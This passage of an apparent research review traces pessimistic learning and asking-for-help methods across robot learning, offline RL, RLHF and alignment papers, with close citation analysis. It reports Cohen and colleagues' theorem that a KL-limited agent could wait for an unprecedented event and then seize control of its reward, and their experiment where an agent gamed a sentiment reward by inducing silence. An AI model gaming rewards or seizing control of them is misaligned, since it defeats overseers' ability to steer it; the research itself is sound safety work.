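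Their robot therefore asks for help when its situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty, as EnsembleDAgger does, by how much the outputs of several networks trained on the person's demonstrations differ. Risk is 1 minus an estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state. The estimate is discounted, so the risk score is also fairly high when the robot is sure to succeed but only after many more steps.

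The user sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps. The program then picks one threshold that 1% of past novelty scores exceed and another that 1% of past risk scores exceed. In one experiment with this budget, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations.

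| Method | Who decides when the person steps in | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions per successful training episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Nobody | 24 of 100 | | |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |

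ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than the other methods but left the person in control for longer, so it gathered more than twice as many human actions per episode as any of them. Some of its advantage may come from the extra training data, but the data can't explain all of it, because a version without the novelty test used 35.1 human actions per episode and succeeded only 49 times in 100.

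In a study with ten participants, each person supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and participants found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs under the next best method. A real surgical robot that had to wind a cable around four pegs succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, and in all 15 with help.

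ThriftyDAgger is not pessimistic in either of the senses this report uses. Its risk score is a single best estimate of the chance of failure and isn't raised when data are scarce. A separate novelty test handles unfamiliar situations. Hoque and colleagues want to save the supervisor's time, and they mention companies such as Waymo that already need people to help their machines. Their funders included the NSF, Google, Siemens, Amazon Robotics and Toyota's research institute.

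Even so, researchers at Berkeley linked the three literatures. Daniel Brown, one of ThriftyDAgger's authors, was the first author of two of the five robot-learning papers that the imitation paper cites. Hoque and colleagues cite a 2020 paper about people who supervise fleets of robots, whose authors include Sergey Levine, who co-wrote the conservative Q-learning paper, and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design*. So before any of these 2021 papers appeared, an offline RL researcher and a contributor to alignment research had worked together on when robots need a person's attention.

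### KnowNo and "uncertainty alignment"

By 2023, roboticists were using language models as planners, and these models often sound confident when they are wrong. KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues, offers a person several next steps when it is uncertain. It sets the threshold for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's confidence scores to build a set of answers that includes the right one at a guaranteed rate.

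For each of 400 example tasks, Ren and colleagues record how far the model's confidence in the correct option falls short of 1. To include the correct option 85% of the time, they sort the 400 shortfalls and take the 341st smallest. If that shortfall is 0.93, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.07. This works because the shortfall on a new task of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 401 possible ranks among the examples, so it is no larger than the 341st with probability at least 341/401, or just over 85%. In practice, they use a slightly stricter threshold, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of examples they might have drawn.

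For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step, so that the threshold's guarantee covers the entire task. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still reached its target, but it would have asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

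They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds up the model's own confidences, starting from the most likely option, until the sum reaches a chosen threshold. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the threshold until both methods planned equally well in simulation.

| Task and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food by preference, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
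| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen errands, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the simpler rule, but still needed it at some point in 92% of the food-sorting trials. In the kitchen trials, it chose correct plans at the promised rate but completed tasks less often, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans. The guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly.

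Ren and colleagues call their goal "uncertainty alignment". They define the phrase, without a citation, as asking for help enough to reach the chosen success rate and no more than necessary. The robot's uncertainty has to match how often it is right, which is a narrower requirement than a capable system sharing its designers' intentions.

The 2023 version lists 65 references. None proposes a pessimistic or mentor-assisted agent like those alignment researchers had designed, but alignment researchers co-wrote several of the papers. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the first two names on *Concrete Problems*, co-wrote one on whether language models know what they know. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote another on expressing uncertainty in words, and Evans had also co-written *Trial without Error*. KnowNo cites both papers for how to measure a language model's confidence. Its reference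 list shows that Ren and colleagues followed some of these researchers' work on language models, but not whether they knew of any alignment paper about asking for help.

The list also omits the robot-learning methods DAgger, SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, three of which address KnowNo's central question of when a robot should turn to a person. Ren and colleagues connect their work to human–robot dialogue and language-model planning instead. Because they left out the best-known work on the question in their own field, the lack of a citation to Cohen and Hutter is weak evidence that they didn't know of that pair's work. A shared employer is also weak evidence that they did. Hutter lists DeepMind as an affiliation on the 2022 imitation paper, and 12 of KnowNo's 14 authors list Google DeepMind, but the company has many separate research teams.

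### Who cited the 2020 agent

The offline RL method that looks most like Cohen and Hutter's agent came out a year after it. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objected that subtracting a penalty at every step can make a learner too pessimistic. Their learner considers many possible value functions for each policy. It keeps those that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded data, meaning that the value of each recorded action is close to the reward it earned plus the discounted value of what came next. It then solves

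max over π of min over f in F(π) of f(s₀, π)

where F(π) is the set of value functions it kept for policy π and s₀ is the starting state.

The value functions for both world-models give a total of 1 for the earlier plan to take C and then D. If only those two are left, this learner values the plan at 1, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. When rewards and transitions are linear in d features and there are few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs about d times less data than Jin and colleagues' for the same guarantee. The exact method is too slow to run, so Xie and colleagues also give a practical version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

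Xie and colleagues' method resembles the 2020 agent only in its formula. Cohen and Hutter choose world-models by credence, while Xie and colleagues choose value functions by how well they fit the data. The formula, a maximum of a minimum, had been standard in robust MDPs for more than 15 years, and Xie and colleagues present their method as an improvement on earlier offline RL, including the work of Kidambi, Kumar, Jin and their colleagues. Rashidinejad and colleagues also thank Nan Jiang, one of Xie's co-authors, which places both papers in the same circle of offline RL theorists.

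Of the five offline RL papers whose reference lists were checked, four from 2020 and the one by Rashidinejad and colleagues, only the paper by Buckman and colleagues cites Cohen and Hutter. This is a small sample, and MOReL, MOPO and conservative Q-learning came out before Cohen and Hutter's paper or at about the same time, so they could have cited it only in a revision. Rashidinejad and colleagues could have found it, since they had nine months, a co-author from alignment research and a reference that led to it.

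## 2023 to 2026: pessimism in language-model training and in theories of asking for help

Two of Rashidinejad's co-authors, Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, applied offline RL's pessimism to language models in January 2023. Cohen and Hutter's ideas developed separately, in research on agents that imitate people or ask them for help. Stuart Russell worked on both lines of research, so his papers can help show how often authors cite related work they know about.

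### Learning rewards from comparisons

Developers often adjust a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. RL then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

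Here r is the reward, so a response worth 1 point more than its rival should win 73% of the time.

The comparisons are a fixed dataset, so a reward model can overrate a response for the same reason that an offline learner overrates an action. Suppose people compare responses A and B 1,000 times and A wins 900, but they compare response C with A only once, and C wins. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the rewards that make these results most probable, so it gives C the highest reward the designer allows. If C is really 1 point worse than A, it will still win that single comparison 27% of the time. More comparisons between A and B would not correct the mistake.

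Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that such errors can persist. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that trusts the maximum-likelihood rewards loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset. They connect this result with Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton's observation that the true quality of a language model's responses first rises and then falls as the model trains against a reward model.

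Their remedy keeps every reward function that is close enough to the maximum-likelihood one to be plausible. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score over that set:

max over π of min over θ of the average of θ · (φ(s, π(s)) − v)

The vector φ lists features of a prompt and a response, θ gives the reward for each feature, and v is a reference point. Because the reward is linear in the features, the worst case over models equals the lower confidence bound, which is the ordinary estimate minus a penalty. The penalty is larger for responses that the comparisons cover poorly.

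If the comparisons cover the best responses well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues simulated their four-response problem 100 times at each of several dataset sizes, from 10 to 500 comparisons. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero with more comparisons, while the ordinary policy's did not.

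### A detail shared with *Inverse Reward Design*

The reference point v is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If every response were worth 10 points more, people would make the same choices. Without a reference point, a pessimist might have to consider reward functions under which every response is terrible. In the example above, if rewards are measured relative to A, then A always scores 0. C's plausible rewards run from well below 0 to well above it, so its worst case is negative and the pessimist chooses A.

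Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common features in the data as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had met the same difficulty in 2017 and got the best results when they used average training conditions as the reference point. Both methods therefore maximize the worst-case reward across possible reward functions, measured relative to something typical of the data. Russell had co-written *Inverse Reward Design* with Hadfield-Menell and the 2021 offline RL paper with Zhu and Jiao, so he could have passed the idea on.

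This resemblance is more specific than a shared worst-case formula, but it is still weak evidence of borrowing. Anyone who takes a worst case over rewards learned from comparisons has to choose a reference point, and a typical case is an obvious candidate. Zhu and colleagues explain their choice with a small example in linear algebra and present it as an addition to the pessimism of earlier offline RL papers. The fifth version of their preprint does not cite *Inverse Reward Design*.

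Zhu and colleagues don't cite Cohen and Hutter or quantilizers. They credit pessimism to Jin, Rashidinejad, Xie and other offline RL researchers, although their stated motive is alignment. Their introduction begins with the alignment problem, and they cite many papers on preference training from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. When they presented the work at a 2023 workshop, its keywords included "Pessimism" and "offline reinforcement learning". *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* also traces the pessimism in several RLHF algorithms to offline RL theory.

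Zhu and colleagues also describe a paper by Daniel Shin, Anca Dragan and Daniel Brown as concurrent. It appeared the same month and trains a pessimistic policy on rewards learned from preferences. Dragan had co-written *Inverse Reward Design* and Brown had co-written ThriftyDAgger, so researchers from alignment and robot learning arrived at much the same combination of pessimism and preference-based rewards as the offline RL theorists.

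### Replacing the penalty for straying

Zhu and colleagues could not run their exact method on neural networks. They suggested conservative Q-learning and similar methods as approximations, and noted that developers already used something that served the same purpose. In RLHF, the language model usually pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

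KL(π‖β) = average over π's responses of log(π(response) / β(response))

where π is the new policy and β the original one. If β would give a certain response 1% of the time and π always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 units, called nats. Zhu and colleagues argue that this penalty keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Buckman and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2020 about offline RL methods that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

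Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, consider the KL penalty a crude substitute for pessimism, because it excludes good policies merely for being different. Their method, PET, makes the reward model itself pessimistic. It starts with an ordinary reward model r and adjusts it to minimize

(average r of the policy's responses − average r of reference responses) + β × prediction error on the comparisons

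where β is now a constant that determines how closely the reward model must fit the data. The policy in this formula draws several responses from a language model, 64 in most of their experiments, and keeps the one with the highest reward. As training goes on, the reward model lowers its scores for whatever it currently favours, unless the comparisons support those scores. Conservative Q-learning trains its value network in nearly the same way.

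Xu and colleagues proved that the resulting policy does about as well as any policy of this kind that the dataset covers, if the true reward function is among those the reward model can represent. They then trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used a larger language model to judge whether each summary was better than one written by a person.

| Reward model | KL penalty during training | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the original model |
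|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on the pessimistic model did not. So PET can replace the penalty, but its average over two runs with different random seeds was only slightly higher, at 41.4% compared with 40.5% for the ordinary method with a KL penalty. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries to the ordinary method's 57% of the time.

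PET helped more when the language model drew 64 responses and kept the best. The win rate was 39.2% with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with the ordinary one. With 128 responses, the gap narrowed, and the win rates were 36.8% and 34.2%.

On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, Xu and colleagues report a score of 98.3 for PET and 95.0 for the best alternative, direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. But PET averaged 96.1 over two seeds, so its other run must have scored about 93.9, lower than either run of direct preference optimization.

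Xu and colleagues credit the need for pessimism to the offline RL review by Levine and colleagues. Their main proof follows a 2024 paper co-written by Zhaoran Wang, who had also co-written Jin and colleagues' paper on pessimistic value iteration. They cite none of the alignment proposals for pessimistic agents. They also don't cite conservative Q-learning, whose training formula is similar to PET's, or the paper by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, which had brought pessimism to RLHF two years earlier. Because they omit even such closely related work, we can infer almost nothing from their reference list about whether they had heard of Cohen and Hutter.

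### Why staying close to an imitator gives weak protection

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, criticize the KL penalty for allowing too much. They point out that it measures distance from a model that imitates people, not from the people themselves.

Suppose the people being imitated would never disable an alarm during a power cut, but the training data contains no power cuts. The data doesn't show what they would do in one, so a careful imitator might give a 1% probability to disabling the alarm. An agent that always disables it then has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the real people, because they would never do it.

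The paper's main theorem extends this to any event that has not happened yet. The imitator is an idealized Bayesian learner that considers every computable hypothesis about the people and gives more credence to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes identical predictions until the event occurs and then predicts that the people will act to maximize the agent's reward. The twin's description is longer because it also has to specify the event, the reward function and a few other things.

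If that takes 30 extra bits, the twin begins with at least 1/2³⁰ of the original's credence. As with Cohen and Hutter's doom model, no observation before the event can change the ratio. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue maximum reward with a total KL divergence of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it continues. If the reward function is flawed and the best way to maximize it is to seize control of it, a KL limit above 30 bits won't prevent the agent from doing so.

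Keeping the doom model under consideration protected the 2020 agent, because a pessimist avoids any action that might lead to doom. In the 2024 paper, the imitator similarly keeps giving a small probability to bad behaviour, but this is dangerous because an agent that seeks reward can exploit that probability.

More training data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest events that had never happened do happen, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. Limiting total variation, another common measure of distance, would be worse, because only the actions that maximize the flawed reward would become more likely, even if the imitator were perfect.

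### An agent that learned to say nothing

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. For each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive a sentiment classifier scored the reply. An empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5.

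The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. It learned to use most of this early to say nothing. Once both sides were silent, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. With the larger budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the 256 tokens allowed.

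A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the imitator, as the theory predicts. The language model GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and chose unmodified Mixtral as the teacher over the agent with the smaller budget 85% of the time, and over the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time.

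Making the conversation longer on the same budget did not make the silences less frequent, and with the larger budget, they became more frequent. Developers who look only at the average divergence per token would therefore miss the problem.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can, within a small budget, push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would be unlikely to produce, but not that the policies with the highest reward are usually simple, which the theorem also requires, or that the behaviour would be dangerous. It was also small, with three agents at the larger budget and four at the smaller, and the researchers discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

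Together, the results for PET and the silent teacher suggest that a small divergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour. PET's summaries, at a divergence of 114, were about as good as the ordinary method's, while the silent teacher, at a divergence of 20, was clearly worse than Mixtral. However, Xu and colleagues tested PET on the same kind of posts it was trained on, so their results don't show how it would handle the unprecedented events that worry Cohen and colleagues.

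### Staying close to a pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the imitator with the one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had described in 2021. Because that imitator uses the lowest probability among its leading hypotheses, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, provided the true hypothesis is among them. This makes the agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator:

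KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator)

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. In the power-cut example, people never disable the alarm under the true hypothesis, so the pessimistic imitator gives that action zero probability, and no finite limit in nats would allow it.

The drawback is that the imitator may leave the agent with too few actions, or none, in which case the agent has to ask a person. The earlier result that the imitator asks less and less often is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards computing it, though they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses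 people.

Offline RL researchers had been using ensembles in pessimistic algorithms since MOReL in 2020, but Cohen and colleagues cite none of that work. They do cite work on quantilizers and papers on robot learning, including SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger. They also cite a 2019 paper on batch RL for dialogue, by Natasha Jaques and others, as an example of a KL penalty. They therefore cite work from all three literatures.

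### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted a guarantee that does not depend on a list of hypotheses about the world. (This Zhu is Hanlin Zhu, not Banghua.) At each step, their agent receives an input, such as a patient's records, and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it at every step. If every payoff is 0.999, the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

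The agent never observes these payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only what the mentor does when asked. Plaut and colleagues assume that this knowledge carries over to similar situations. If the mentor has shown the agent what to do in one situation, taking the same action in a situation at distance D lowers the payoff by at most L × D, for some constant L.

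Even with this assumption, they prove that an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps cannot be safe in general. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. The agent can't use the safe action in one section to work out which action is safe in another.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and L equal to 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent has to guess in those sections, and it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.000025, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly survive. With longer runs and suitably chosen sections, the agent's chance of survival falls towards zero.

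The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm combines two reasons for asking:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and asks at random on a fixed share of steps. When a candidate disagrees with the mentor's answer, its weight falls. On other steps, the agent draws a candidate according to the weights and considers the action it recommends.
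2. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If even that one is too far away, it asks. Otherwise, it acts.

The random questions limit how often the agent makes a mistake, and the distance rule limits how bad each mistake can be. If a single number describes each input, L is 1 and there are a million steps, then under the theorem's settings the agent asks at random on 10% of steps and whenever the nearest relevant example is more than 0.0001 away. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so its total chance of catastrophe is at most about one percentage point higher than the mentor's.

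The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs become more complicated. By the same calculation, with ten numbers per input, the agent asks for help on 72% of steps and the risk still rises by 52 percentage points. Longer runs improve the result because the agent can ask more questions in total, but halving the added risk would take a run about two million times longer.

The computation can also be enormous. For a class of policies whose VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) is 5, the one-number example could require weights for about 10²⁸ candidates. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the running time needs to be improved. They also leave open whether an agent can do something similar in an MDP, where its actions affect what happens next and it must earn reward as well as avoid disaster.

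Plaut and colleagues' agent is not pessimistic in either of this report's senses. Its second reason for asking is much closer to García and Fernández's 2012 rule, under which an agent called a teacher when the nearest stored state was too far away. However, Plaut and colleagues look only at past situations where the mentor took the proposed action. They do not mention the 2012 rule in their related-work section, and they mention imitation learning there only briefly, to say that they know of no relevant technical implications.

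### A mentor who walks past

All these theories assume that someone answers when the agent asks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, studied what happens when a robot needs help from strangers on the street. Their delivery robot had two lenses that opened when it met an ambiguous obstacle. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help.

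The researchers controlled the robot remotely and deliberately got it stuck at three locations over nine days. In the first days, most people walked past without paying much attention. The researchers added a waving flagpole, which did not increase engagement much, so they also tried a two-note beep. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee would not hold for an agent under these conditions, because their proof assumes that every question is answered.

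This study also shows that research on robots asking for help can be separate from the other two fields. Its related-work section covers human–computer and human–robot interaction, but not pessimism in offline RL or the alignment proposals.

### Silence from an author who knew

Russell knew of work on pessimism in both alignment and offline RL, and he had an opportunity to cite some of it in three of his papers.

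| Paper | *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) | Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and colleagues, March 2021 version | No citation | |
| Cohen and colleagues (2024), full reference list | No citation | No citation |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024), related-work section | Citation | No citation |

In their related-work section, Plaut and colleagues discuss Cohen and Hutter, the 2021 imitation paper, Kosoy, and Mindermann and colleagues. They group these as Bayesian approaches to asking for help and object that such approaches need a list containing the true world-model, or a good approximation, and a practical way to update credences. The section doesn't mention pessimism in offline RL, which is understandable because an offline learner has nobody to ask and Plaut and colleagues' agent never sees a reward. Cohen and colleagues had more reason to mention that work,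 because Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, also at Berkeley, had already interpreted the KL penalty in RLHF as a kind of pessimism.

So Russell and his co-authors had three opportunities to cite his own work across the gap between alignment and offline RL, and took none of them. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, but Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a small sample, gives an estimate of 20%. At that rate, a missing citation would lower the probability that the authors knew a paper only from 50% to about 44%. Even the 20% estimate is rough, because the three cases share an author and other people may have compiled the bibliographies.

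However, researchers can know a paper without taking an idea from it. Cohen and colleagues name the source of their pessimistic imitator, Zhu and colleagues name the offline RL papers behind their pessimism, and Xu and colleagues name the paper whose proof they follow. We can't use these examples to estimate how often people borrow without credit, because we know about the borrowing from the citations. But the examples fit the idea that authors usually cite a work when they use its method and often leave it out when they merely know about it. A missing citation is therefore better evidence that authors didn't borrow from a work than that they didn't know about it.
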